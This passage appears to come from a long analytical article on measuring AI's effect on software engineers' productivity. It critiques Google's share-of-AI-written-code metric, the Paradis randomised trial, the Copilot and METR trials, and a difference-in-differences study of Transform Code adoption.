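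Another possibility is that Google dropped pasted text from the total at some point. The 75% share in April 2026 would then be only slightly above the 70.6% of March 2025. This can't fully explain the figures if Google calculated the 50% and the 75% in the same way, because the share without pasted text would have had to fall from 70.6% to 50% and then rise to 75% within about a year.

It still seems likely that the share rose a lot, given how much more work engineers were handing to agents by 2026, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 25% and 75% figures, eighteen months apart, may measure different things, and the 2.6% figure, from four years before the 75% one, almost certainly measures something different from it.

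Google's figure is also hard to compare with those from other companies. EconoTimes reports it alongside a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Although this is close to Google's 50% for that autumn, Sonar's figure is based on personal estimates and includes code that people wrote with AI's help.

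### Why a high share may save little time

The share of code written by AI is a count of characters, and typing them is only part of an engineer's work. Most of an engineer's day goes to reading, designing, testing, reviewing and talking to people, which the count leaves out. For illustration, suppose an engineer without AI would spend one hour of an eight-hour day typing code. If AI supplied 70.6% of that text, and reading it took no time, the engineer would save 42 minutes, or about 9% of the day.

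The 9% is not a firm upper limit either, because the formula gives every character the same weight. A good suggestion may supply a function name that the engineer would have spent five minutes looking up, so a few characters can save far more time than they take to type. A long list of imported libraries, which is tedious but easy to write, can count for ten times as much as the short condition that makes the program correct.

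The share also leaves out the time engineers spend reading suggestions. Google counts characters when an engineer accepts them, even if the engineer later deletes them. An engineer who accepts 60 characters, deletes them all and types 40 others has an AI share of 60%, though none of the AI's text remains in the file. This case is extreme, but Nguyen and colleagues found that within half an hour, engineers change or delete much of the code they accept. It would be better to count the characters that remain when the changelist enters the repository. Google's migration teams do something close to this when they compare an AI tool's first draft with the submitted version.

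Finally, the share can rise because AI writes more code, even if engineers do just as much work as before. If a model uses 300 characters to solve a problem that an engineer would have solved in 100, the AI share goes up and the reviewer has three times as much to read. The extra code may be useful, for instance if it consists of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, but then the benefit is better-tested code rather than time saved for the engineer.

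Google's engineers acknowledge these limits. Chandra and Tabachnyk call the percentage of new characters written by AI a "rough measure of impact". Tabachnyk and colleagues describe it as a proxy and say that real changes in productivity are harder to measure.

Nikolov and colleagues are more favourable to a stricter measure, the proportion of AI-generated code that engineers commit to the repository. In their migration work, they found it a good proxy for time saved in most cases, though it could understate the benefit. Developers told them that even a flawed draft was valuable because it quickly showed which code needed changing. An engineer might rewrite much of the draft and still finish sooner. Nikolov and colleagues therefore judged their projects by the total time taken, including finding the places to change, reviewing the edits and releasing them.

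### Why Google tracked it anyway

The share has advantages for the people who build the tools. The logs produce it for every engineer with almost no extra work. It also responds quickly to changes in a tool. The test of a fuller prompt needed two weeks, while the test of build repair took 11 weeks and involved half of the company's developers. A team that tries a new idea every few weeks can't run a test of that size each time. According to Chandra and Tabachnyk, having such a measure was one reason completion was the first LLM tool that Google deployed to its engineers.

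The share also reflects faults that testing the model alone would miss. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe a funnel of lost opportunities between an engineer's action and a useful edit. The model's confidence may be too low for it to make a suggestion, or the suggestion may be late, poor or unnoticed. Each of these losses lowers the number of accepted characters. If the share drops after an update, the team knows that something has gone wrong and can check the delay, the number of suggestions shown and the acceptance rate to find out what.

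A team that aimed only to raise the share could do so by showing engineers many more suggestions, since engineers would accept a few more of them. Tabachnyk and colleagues guarded against this by trying to increase the share while keeping the acceptance rate steady, which they treated as a sign of quality and of how much the tool annoyed people. Chandra and Tabachnyk likewise mention setting targets for acceptance, to balance the value of suggestions against the effort of reviewing them. Tracking acceptance is a sensible safeguard against useless suggestions, but a weaker one against suggestions that engineers accept and then spend a long time correcting.

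These advantages apply to a tool that offers one suggestion at a time, and they shrink as agents take over whole tasks. When an engineer hands a task to an agent, AI writes close to 100% of the code, whether the agent finishes in ten minutes or needs three attempts and a morning of corrections. A share that is already 75% can also rise by only a third, however much faster the work becomes. This may be why, as Fraga reports, Pichai no longer considered the percentage relevant by October 2026.

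Pichai had already begun to quote a different measure, delivery time. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by having AI models restructure existing code. Delivery time is much closer to what the share of AI-written code was supposed to represent. But this figure was a forecast for a single team that Pichai had picked as an example, and the two-year baseline was also an estimate.

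## How much faster did engineers finish a set task with AI?

In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues at Google gave 96 engineers the same programming task, let half of them use AI and timed everyone. They could therefore measure how long the task took without AI, whereas Pichai's forecast for the Chrome project relies on an estimate of how long the work would have taken. They estimate that AI cut the time by about 21%, but their data are compatible with anything from 40% less time to 3% more.

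### One task for 96 engineers

In June and July 2024, a team separate from the researchers recruited full-time software engineers by email. To qualify, engineers needed at least a year at Google, a good command of C++ and some experience with the kind of task in the trial. They also had to submit code to the monorepo and use Cider V as their main editor. These requirements limited the trial to people who already knew Google's systems, so the result may not apply to new hires.

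Each engineer filled in a questionnaire and then had up to half an hour of training on the AI features. Paradis and colleagues then randomly assigned 48 engineers to work with AI and 48 to work without it. They trained everyone as an added incentive to take part, but the order also made the comparison fairer, because both groups had the same preparation and their group assignment could not affect their answers about their coding habits.

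The AI group switched on code completion, Smart Paste and Natural Language to Code, which edits code from a short written instruction, much like Transform Code. The control group switched all three off. Both groups otherwise got the same instructions. None of the features was an agent, so the engineers with AI still did the work themselves.

The task was to build a service that logs messages from a made-up product to Google's internal file storage. Engineers started from a changelist of ten files and 474 lines, which they had never seen. They had to find out how Google handles this kind of logging, write and edit C++, and update the files that define the data, the build and the tests. Eight engineers tried the task in advance, half of them with AI, and the researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

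The times came from Google's logs, so nobody had to estimate their own. The task counted as done when all the tests passed.

### Is the saving 16%, 21% or 26%?

Of the 96 engineers, 93 finished. They took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 minutes without it, a reduction of 16%.

This 18-minute gap is not statistically significant, because individual times varied so widely, from 4.4 to 271 minutes. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard errors, runs from about 42 minutes saved to 6 minutes lost.

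Paradis and colleagues ran their tests on the logarithm of each engineer's time instead. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so halving the time lowers the natural logarithm by 0.69, whether the drop is from 200 minutes to 100 or from 60 to 30. This makes sense because AI is more likely to save a share of the work than a fixed number of minutes. Logarithms also reduce the influence of very slow engineers. Someone who takes four and a half hours raises a group's average time a lot, but its average logarithm much less.

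On the logarithmic scale, the AI group was significantly faster (p = 0.038). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 4 of every 100 such trials.

The paper gives the average logarithm of task time as 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the control group, which would mean AI made engineers slower. Paradis and colleagues appear to have swapped the two numbers, because the AI group's average in minutes was lower and all their other analyses also suggest that AI made engineers faster. With the numbers switched, typical times would be about 74 minutes with AI and 99 without, a reduction of roughly 26%.

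Part of that reduction probably came from luck in how the groups were made up. In the AI group, 44% of engineers reported coding for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. These engineers finished about 32% faster than the others, after allowing for which group they were in. Paradis and colleagues corrected for such differences with a regression, which estimates the effect of AI among otherwise similar engineers:

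log(time) = β₀ + β₁·AI + β₂·hours + β₃·level + β₄·AI use + error

AI is 1 for an engineer in the AI group and 0 for one in the control group. Hours is 1 for engineers who code for at least five hours a day and 0 for the rest. Level is the engineer's seniority, and AI use is the number of kinds of work in which the engineer often used AI tools before the trial. The estimate for β₁ is −0.24, so AI multiplies the time by e^(−0.24), or about 0.79, which is a 21% reduction.

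The difference in coding hours explains almost all of the change from 26% to 21%. The share of heavy coders was 16 percentage points higher in the AI group, and the coefficient for heavy coding is −0.38. Multiplying the two gives about −0.06, which is the difference between the AI coefficients of −0.30 (26% less time) and −0.24 (21% less time).

| How the groups are compared | Estimated cut in time | Significant at the 5% level? |
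|---|---|---|
| Average minutes, no corrections | 16% | No |
| Logarithms, corrected for C++ use and logging expertise | 26% | Yes |
| Logarithms, corrected for hours, level and AI use | 21% | No (p = 0.086) |
| Logarithms, with all five corrections | 22% | No |

The 95% interval for the coefficient of −0.24 runs from −0.51 to 0.03. Since e^(−0.51) is about 0.60 and e^(0.03) is about 1.03, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 40% less time to 3% more.

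Paradis and colleagues write in their summary that AI "significantly shortened" the time and that their best estimate is about 21%. Both statements are correct, but they come from different analyses, and the 21% estimate is not statistically significant. The paper acknowledges this in its results, which call the hypothesis about the corrected effect only "partially supported". The distinction does not matter much, because p-values of 0.038 and 0.086 are not very different as evidence. AI probably saved time on this task, but how much is very uncertain.

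The average in minutes is arguably more useful than the average logarithm to a company that wants to know how many hours AI would save in total, because total time is the average time multiplied by the number of tasks. The 16% saving in average minutes may be smaller than the saving calculated from logarithms because AI helped fast engineers more than slow ones, or because a few very short times pulled down the AI group's average logarithm.

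The shortest time, 4.4 minutes, is suspicious for a task that the researchers expected to take at least half an hour. The average times cover only the 93 engineers who finished, but the regressions are labelled as covering all 96, so someone who gave up almost immediately may count as extremely fast in the regressions. Paradis and colleagues do not say whether the engineer with the 4.4-minute time finished the task or which group they were in.

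The engineer who finished in 4.4 minutes could noticeably change the result. That time lowers the average logarithm of completion time in a group of 48 by about 0.06, a quarter of the estimated effect. Leaving this engineer out would, roughly calculated, reduce the estimated time saving from 21% to about 16% if they were in the AI group, or raise it to about 26% if they were in the control group.

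The trial was also small for detecting a 21% time saving. With this much variation between engineers, detecting one four times out of five would take roughly 250 people. Paradis and colleagues consider the trial large enough to test the main effect, and it would have been if the saving were about 50%.

### Did heavy coders and senior engineers gain more?

Engineers who coded for five or more hours a day were faster overall, and they may also have gained more from AI. Paradis and colleagues tested this with an interaction term, which lets the effect of AI differ between these engineers and the rest. They estimated that AI cut task time by about 13% for engineers who coded for up to four hours a day and by about 35% for those who coded more.

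The difference is not statistically significant, although it sounds large. The interaction coefficient is −0.29 and its standard error is also 0.29, while a coefficient usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. Only about 13 engineers in the control group were heavy coders, so a few unusually slow people among them could have produced the whole pattern.

Paradis and colleagues nevertheless count this hypothesis as partially supported, partly because the regression as a whole was significant (p = 0.018). This is weak support, because a significant regression suggests only that AI, coding hours and their interaction together help to predict an engineer's time, which could be true even if AI helped everyone equally.

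The evidence on whether senior engineers gained more from AI is weaker still. Engineers spent about 15% less time on the task for each step up Google's job ladder, but that figure combines those who had AI with those who didn't. The test of whether AI's effect varied with seniority had a p-value of 0.706, meaning that if it didn't, chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong about 70% of the time. The paper's discussion still suggests that senior engineers may benefit more, perhaps because AI could not yet close a skill gap on a complex task, which is a reasonable idea, but the trial provides almost no evidence for it.

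Engineers who were already frequent users of AI tools did not gain significantly more either. More surprisingly, neither expertise in logging nor regular use of C++ predicted who would finish quickly. Paradis and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been too similar for an effect to show, because everyone recruited had experience of both.

### How well does the trial represent everyday work?

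The trial's main strength is that engineers did not choose whether to use AI, but its main weakness is that everyone did the same task. Even with thousands of participants, the trial would have shown only how much AI helps engineers add this logging service. AI might help far more with writing tests and far less with finding an obscure fault.

Paradis and colleagues tried to choose a typical task, starting from the simpler exercise in an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot and looking for something closer to what Google's engineers do regularly. They concede that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution, and that a task short enough for a trial limits how far the result applies. They also required the task to involve the full range of Google's developer tools, which presumably means tools like code search and testing as much as AI. Still, a team evaluating its own tools could easily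 pick a task that suits those tools.

All the participants were new to the code. Engineers who have maintained a piece of software for years already know which file to change and what the functions are called, so a tool that supplies this information saves them less time. Many of Google's engineers presumably work mostly on code they know well, so the trial may overstate the benefit for them.

The control group had to work without tools it normally had. All three features were available to every engineer at Google before the trial, although some used them much more than others. Someone who has relied on completion for a year may be slower without it than someone who never had it, at least for an afternoon, which would make AI look more useful than it is. The AI group was told to use the features, whereas engineers can ignore them in ordinary work when they don't help. That might make AI look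 less useful than it is.

The engineers also knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in a trial like this. Those with AI may have tried harder because they knew that colleagues were evaluating the tools. Measuring time from logs instead of engineers' own estimates removes one source of bias, but it doesn't correct for differences in effort. The separate recruiting team helped keep the tools' developers from choosing favourable participants, though the researchers still designed the study and analysed the results.

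Paradis and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, as they acknowledge. Two solutions can pass the same tests even if one is much harder to read or change. Engineers also had to update test files as part of the task, and the paper does not explain whether they could alter the tests used to determine when they were done. If AI users finished sooner but left more for a reviewer to correct, the trial would have measured the time they saved but not the reviewer's extra work.

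*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents produce much more code at once than the features in Google's trial did, so these problems may have been smaller in the trial.

Paradis and colleagues warned that their estimate might not apply beyond their own tools or the summer of 2024. They expected the effect to grow as models improved and engineers got better at using them.

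### Copilot trials with freelancers and at three companies

The earlier trial that inspired Google's task found a much larger time saving. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

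These averages cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group, and leave out more than a quarter of the participants. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Participants could see but not change the twelve tests used to judge whether the server worked. As in Google's trial, nobody checked the quality of the code, and some of the researchers worked for the company that made the tool.

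Paradis and colleagues think the gap between 56% and 21% most likely comes from differences between the participants. The freelancers were probably a more mixed group than Google's engineers, and Peng and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained more. The difference in tasks explains the gap at least as well. The freelancers wrote a simple web server, and the model had probably seen similar programs in training because many public examples exist, whereas Google's task required knowledge of internal systems. Chance may also have contributed, because the two intervals overlap between 21% and 40%.

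Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, avoided relying on a single task by studying ordinary work. They analysed three experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week.

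Many developers who were offered Copilot didn't take it up. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on developers who started using Copilot because they had access. The effect of offering the tool was smaller. Everyone in the AI group of Google's trial had to switch the features on, so the 26% estimate for actual users is the better comparison.

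Even with thousands of people, the estimate is imprecise because output varies so much from week to week. Its standard error of 10.3 percentage points gives an interval from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

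The 26% figure is close to Google's result, but that is weak evidence that either number is right. Converted to tasks per hour, Google's interval runs from about 3% fewer to 67% more, so almost any moderate gain would fall within it.

Cui and colleagues looked for signs of worse code. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the rate of successful builds fell by about 17%. Less experienced developers again gained more, whereas Paradis and colleagues suggest that more senior developers do.

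### Why did METR find a slowdown?

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed.

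Differences in skill between people mattered much less in this design than in Google's, because each developer worked on some tasks with AI and on others without it. The tasks were also real and varied, and the developers had described them before they knew whether they could use AI. The times included revisions after code review. However, the study had only 16 developers, and they reported their own times, although screen recordings provided a check.

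The interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, which barely overlaps with Google's range of 40% less to 3% more. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

Weaker tools are also an unlikely explanation. METR's developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which could search a project, edit several files and run commands. These tools were newer than those in Google's trial and could do more by themselves. Google's tools had the advantage of being built into its own systems, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

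Familiarity with the code is a better explanation. METR's developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had made about 1,500 contributions each. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. AI helped more with unfamiliar tasks, such as writing a type of test for the first time. Google's engineers were all working on code they had never seen.

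The projects also had high standards and many unwritten rules, which the AI tools' code often didn't meet. Developers accepted less than 44% of the AI-generated code and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Google's task, by contrast, had a clear end point and no reviewer to satisfy.

METR's developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. Peng's freelancers underestimated the benefit, estimating a 35% gain when the measured saving was 56%. Both results suggest that Google was right to time its engineers from logs.

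METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data unreliable for this reason. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

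METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time by 18% for ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for 47 new developers. Both intervals include zero, and both estimates are probably too low, because the missing tasks were those developers expected AI to help with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 6% speedup over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

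| Trial | People | Work | AI tools | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | A simple web server | Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Ordinary work | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests | About 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | A logging service in unfamiliar code | Three Cider V features, 2024 | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
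| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Tasks in projects they knew well | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | 10 open-source developers | Tasks in their own projects | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | 47 open-source developers | Tasks in their own projects | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

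One remedy METR considered was to give everyone a fixed task, as Google had done. Developers then can't hold back the work best suited to AI, although they can still refuse to take part. Refusal was probably less of a problem in Google's trial, because its control group gave up only three fairly simple features for a few hours.

Surveys don't require finding people who will work without AI, but they depend on people's guesses. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts that the true gains are so large, partly because the developers in its first trial had overestimated theirs by about 40 percentage points.

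METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had AI. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, or 45% less time. The switch between models saved a larger share of time on this task than Google's researchers had estimated in 2024 for using AI instead of working without it.

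## Did engineers who adopted AI editing complete more changes?

Tabachnyk and colleagues studied whether Transform Code, which edits code in response to a short written instruction, helps engineers get more done over months of ordinary work, which a fixed task lasting a few hours can't show. They estimate that engineers who adopted it in 2024 submitted 17.5% more changelists a month as a result. But these engineers spent about as much time coding each changelist as before, so they probably spent more hours coding in total, and the tool probably didn't cause all of that increase.

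### How Transform Code works

The engineer selects some code, presses a shortcut or clicks a button, and types an instruction into a small window. Instructions average 37 characters, about the length of "use the new logger in this function".

The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code. It receives the relevant files, the instruction, and a second copy of the selected code with markers at its start and end. It returns only the edits and a few unchanged lines that the editor uses to place each edit. All this takes less than a second on average.

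The editor then shows the proposal inside the original code, with added and deleted lines marked, and the engineer can accept it, discard it or try again. Checking matters because a proposal can look right and still be wrong. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer selected a loop and wrote "simplify this", and the model returned simpler code that no longer did the same thing.

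Nam and colleagues analysed four weeks of logs in early 2025 from engineers who used the feature at least 24 times in that period. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous instruction word for word, at the same place and within ten minutes, presumably because the first result was unsatisfactory. In rare cases, an engineer sent the same instruction up to 13 times.

Accepting an AI edit did not always complete the change. When engineers worked on the same code again within ten minutes, their next action was most often to delete something (33%) or type (29%). Some were correcting the AI's edit, and others had probably moved on to the next step.

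Many failures came from vague instructions. Nam and colleagues examined 72 requests with unsatisfactory results and found that 28 left out specifics such as a variable's name or type, and 28 did not explain how to make the change. Engineers rarely put much effort into rewording an instruction. This is understandable, because a careful instruction for a small edit can take as long to write as the edit itself.

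### The tests that shaped it

To make Transform Code easier to find, Google tried a floating button that appeared next to any code an engineer selected. In a month-long A/B test with over 10,000 engineers per group, the button raised the number of instructions by 40% and the number of people who sent at least one by 64%. Instructions per user therefore fell by about 15% (1.40/1.64 ≈ 0.85), which suggests the button mostly brought in people who used the feature lightly.

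Google also changed how the editor displays a proposal. The new display no longer highlights unchanged lines, and it labels a moved line as moved instead of showing a deletion and an addition. In an A/B test, this cut the time engineers spent reviewing proposals by 7% and raised acceptance by 2.2%, or by 4.5% for larger edits.

Google had trained the model on code that had already passed review, so when it edited unfinished code, it tended to delete half-written lines or correct things nobody had asked about. Google let volunteers who rejected a proposal record the edit they had wanted. It then removed the poor examples and trained the model on about 400 of the rest. Acceptance rose from 55% to 63% in an A/B test.

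After these improvements, engineers accepted 68% of proposals, and the average user sent 11 instructions a week. Tabachnyk and colleagues do not report whether any of the A/B tests changed the number of changelists engineers submitted. They used an observational study to examine that question.

### Comparing adopters with other engineers

The study compared about 36,000 developers who adopted Transform Code between January and December 2024 with about 18,000 who had not adopted it by the end of the year. The data ran from November 2023 to December 2024, so they covered every adopter before and after adoption.

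A rise in output after adoption is not enough to show that a tool works. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that the number of saved changes rose by a median of 223% when established open-source projects adopted OpenHands, an AI agent. The paper does not attribute this rise to the agent, because the projects might have become busier anyway.

Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by subtracting the change among people who did not adopt. Here is an invented example, in changelists per developer per month:

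| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2 |

If the adopters had followed the same trend as everyone else, their output would have risen from 10 changelists to 11. It rose to 13, so the estimated effect of the tool is two extra changelists, a gain of 18%. This estimate assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption can hold even though adopters already submitted more at the start.

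Google's engineers adopted the tool in different months, which complicates the comparison. An older method estimates one average effect with a single regression, partly by comparing later adopters with earlier ones. If the March adopters submitted many more changelists at first and then slowed down in September, their decline would make the September adopters look more productive than they were.

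Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each month. In its simplest form, the effect in month t on engineers who adopted in month g is

effect(g, t) = (adopters' average change from month g − 1 to month t) − (non-adopters' average change over the same months).

For engineers who adopted in March, the effect in June is their average change from February to June minus the change among non-adopters over the same period. With twelve monthly groups and data up to December, there are 78 such effects, which the method combines into one average. According to the survey *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), one advantage is that the result still makes sense when the effect differs between groups or changes over time.

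The method can also adjust for known differences between the groups, for instance by giving more weight to non-adopters who resemble the adopters. Google's researchers accounted for each developer's role, region, seniority, time at the company and programming language, and for the type and usual size of their changelists.

If engineers adopt the tool because they expect it to help them a lot, the estimate will still be right for adopters, though it may be too high for everyone else. But Callaway and Sant'Anna point out that the estimate assumes people don't choose when to adopt based on how they expect to perform without the tool. An engineer who adopts just as their output is about to rise anyway violates this assumption.

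### A 17.5% rise in changelists

| Measure | Estimated effect of adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Changelists per developer per month | 17.5% more | 15.9% to 19.0% more |
| Average length of an investigation session | 3.6% shorter | 3.2% to 3.9% shorter |
| Active coding time per changelist, allowing for its size | No significant change | Not given |

With an effect of this size, a developer who would otherwise submit 20 changelists a month would submit 23.5. An investigation session begins when a developer leaves the editor to search for information and ends when they return to editing code. Cutting 3.6% from a ten-minute session saves about 22 seconds.

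The effect on changelists was largest in the first two months after adoption, then shrank but stayed above zero. Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest that the early peak may come from excitement about a new tool.

Open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor showed a similar pattern. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 such projects with 1,380 similar ones, also using difference-in-differences. The projects using Cursor saved 55% more changes in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, but the gain then disappeared. The average increase over the whole period was 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers think that developers tried the tool eagerly on work that suited it, became frustrated with its limits and used it less. They also expect large companies to differ, because managers and training may keep people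 using a tool.

It is hard to tell how quickly the effect faded at Google, because the estimates for later months after adoption cover fewer people. The study had almost a year of data on engineers who adopted in January but only one month on those who adopted in December. If January's adopters gained more than others throughout, the average gain would stay relatively high in later months even if each engineer's gain was shrinking. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend following the same groups over the whole period to avoid this problem. Tabachnyk and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

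### Why didn't each changelist take less time?

Total coding time is the number of changelists multiplied by the time each one takes. If an engineer goes from 20 changelists a month to 23.5 and still spends three hours coding each one, their coding time rises from 60 hours a month to 70.5.

A tool that speeds up coding should reduce the time spent on each changelist. To submit 17.5% more changelists in the same hours, engineers would have to spend about 15% less time on each (0.175/1.175 ≈ 0.15). A drop that large would probably have shown up in a study of 54,000 people. In Google's test of build repair, by contrast, coding time per changelist fell by about as much as the number of changelists rose.

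Shorter investigation sessions cannot account for the extra 10.5 hours a month. A 3.6% saving would have freed that much time only if engineers had spent about 290 hours a month on investigation, which is far more than a full-time job. They may also have needed fewer sessions, but the study reports only the average session length.

Engineers may have split their work into smaller changelists, which would raise the count without any extra coding. The measure of coding time adjusts for changelist size, so it would not detect this. But the researchers got similar results when they analysed changelists of different sizes separately, so splitting is less likely to be the main explanation.

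Engineers may also have chosen to code more because the tool made coding easier or more pleasant. They might, for example, have fixed small problems they would otherwise have left alone. This would be a real effect of AI, but the extra hours would have to come from longer days or from other work, such as design or reviewing colleagues' code, and the number of changelists does not measure what engineers gave up.

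The most worrying possibility is that engineers tended to adopt the tool just as they moved from planning to coding, when they had more use for it. Their output would then have risen in the month of adoption anyway.

This wouldn't need to happen often to produce the whole result. Suppose adopters averaged 20 changelists a month beforehand, and some of them went from 10 to 30 when they moved from planning to coding. If about one adopter in six first tried Transform Code at that point, the group's average would rise by about 3.5 changelists, or 17.5%, even if the tool had no effect.

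It would also explain why time per changelist stayed the same, since engineers would have been coding for longer, not faster. Because periods of heavy coding end, the apparent benefit would be greatest soon after adoption, as it was in the study. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) warns that parallel trends are likely to fail when people decide to adopt because of temporary circumstances that also affect their current results.

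The amount of use is another reason for doubt. The average user sends 11 instructions a week, or about 48 a month, and accepts about 33 of the proposals. For that use to produce 3.5 extra changelists, every nine or ten accepted edits would have to yield one. Some edits save an engineer a long search, but that is still a lot to expect from a tool meant for small changes. Engineers probably used it even less in 2024, because use per person was still growing quickly when Tabachnyk and colleagues wrote their paper.

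### Do the researchers' checks rule this out?

Tabachnyk and colleagues first looked at the months before adoption and found no significant difference in trend between adopters and non-adopters. This is useful evidence against a gradual change, such as adopters already speeding up over the year. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden switch from planning to coding, which may not show up in the preceding months. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that trends can match exactly before adoption even if they would have diverged afterwards without the tool. Callaway and Sant'Anna call the assumption that they would not have diverged "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe what adopters would have done without the tool.

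The researchers also tried a simpler fixed-effects model and got a roughly similar result. That makes an error in the averaging less likely, but both methods give a wrong estimate if engineers adopt at the start of a busy period. The result also changed little when the researchers excluded engineers who had adopted other AI tools earlier, so the gain was probably not a delayed effect of those tools. Engineers might still have started using several AI tools in the same month.

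In the most relevant check, Tabachnyk and colleagues excluded users whose active coding time changed a lot. This should have removed engineers who had just moved from planning to coding, yet the estimate stayed roughly the same. That supports a real effect, although they report neither the new estimate nor how large a change led to exclusion.

The check also doesn't resolve the puzzle about coding time. If the remaining engineers submitted about 17.5% more changelists of the same size, and each changelist took as long as before, their total coding time must still have risen by about 17.5%. So either the cutoff was loose enough to keep engineers with sizeable increases, or the time per changelist did fall in this smaller group. A table of total coding time before and after adoption would help show which.

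Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the phase of an engineer's work, such as planning or active coding, could influence when the engineer adopts the tool, and that they can't guarantee the exact size of the increase. But they argue that a gain lasting several months points to a real change in productivity.

That argument is partly convincing, but a large project can keep an engineer coding for months. Changes in the comparison group could also create the appearance of a lasting gain. Engineers who moved towards management during 2024 would have submitted fewer changelists and had little reason to try an editing tool. Their lower output would pull down the non-adopters' trend and make the adopters look better for the rest of the year.

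Transform Code probably increased output somewhat. Engineers keep choosing to use it, and Paradis and colleagues found a likely time saving in a randomised trial that included a similar feature. But the true effect is more likely below 17.5% than above it, and could be well below.

### Why is the interval so narrow?

The 95% interval of 15.9% to 19.0% accounts only for chance variation, which is small with 54,000 people, so the true effect could still be much smaller. If the true effect were 5% and the timing of adoption added another 12.5 percentage points, the estimate would still be about 17.5%, with an interval just as narrow.

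*Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) revisits a 1970s job-training programme that had been tested in a randomised experiment, so the difference-in-differences estimate can be checked against the experimental one. The estimated gain in yearly earnings was $1,794 in the experiment. Difference-in-differences, comparing the same trainees with people from outside the experiment, gave an estimate of $3,621, about twice as much.

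The usual check did not reveal the error, because earnings in the two groups had followed similar trends before the training. The standard error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, was slightly smaller for the wrong estimate (610) than for the experiment (671). Correcting for differences such as age and education lowered the estimate to $2,436, which was still about a third too high. Google's study makes similar corrections, which may well have removed only part of its bias.

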